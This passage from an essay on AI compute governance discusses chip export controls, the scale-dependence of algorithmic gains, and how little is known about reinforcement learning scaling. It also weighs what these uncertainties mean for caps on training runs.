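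The same distinction matters for export controls on chips. Barnett thinks that countries subject to them probably already have enough hardware for current algorithmic research. But a country that can discover a scale-dependent method may still be unable to train at the scales where it saves the most compute.

### What reinforcement learning leaves open

Most of the evidence in these disputes concerns pre-training loss, although much recent progress probably came from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning and reasoning from their study, Barnett lists only pre-training innovations, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

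Tillman expects the value of reinforcement learning to depend on scale, because a model can only learn from successes if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose training allows 16 attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6 percent chance of at least one success, while a model that solves it once in 20 has a 56 percent chance. Pre-training a larger model could therefore turn a nearly useless method into a productive one. But he knows of no conclusive evidence for this. A clean test would be hard to design because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages that also affect the result, and because its main benefit may be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, which there is no agreed way to measure.

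A cap on training runs would stay effective for longer if reinforcement learning worked well only on models pre-trained above the cap. If reinforcement learning works well on smaller models, developers could keep improving them by building better training problems, and pre-training loss curves would do little to predict these gains.
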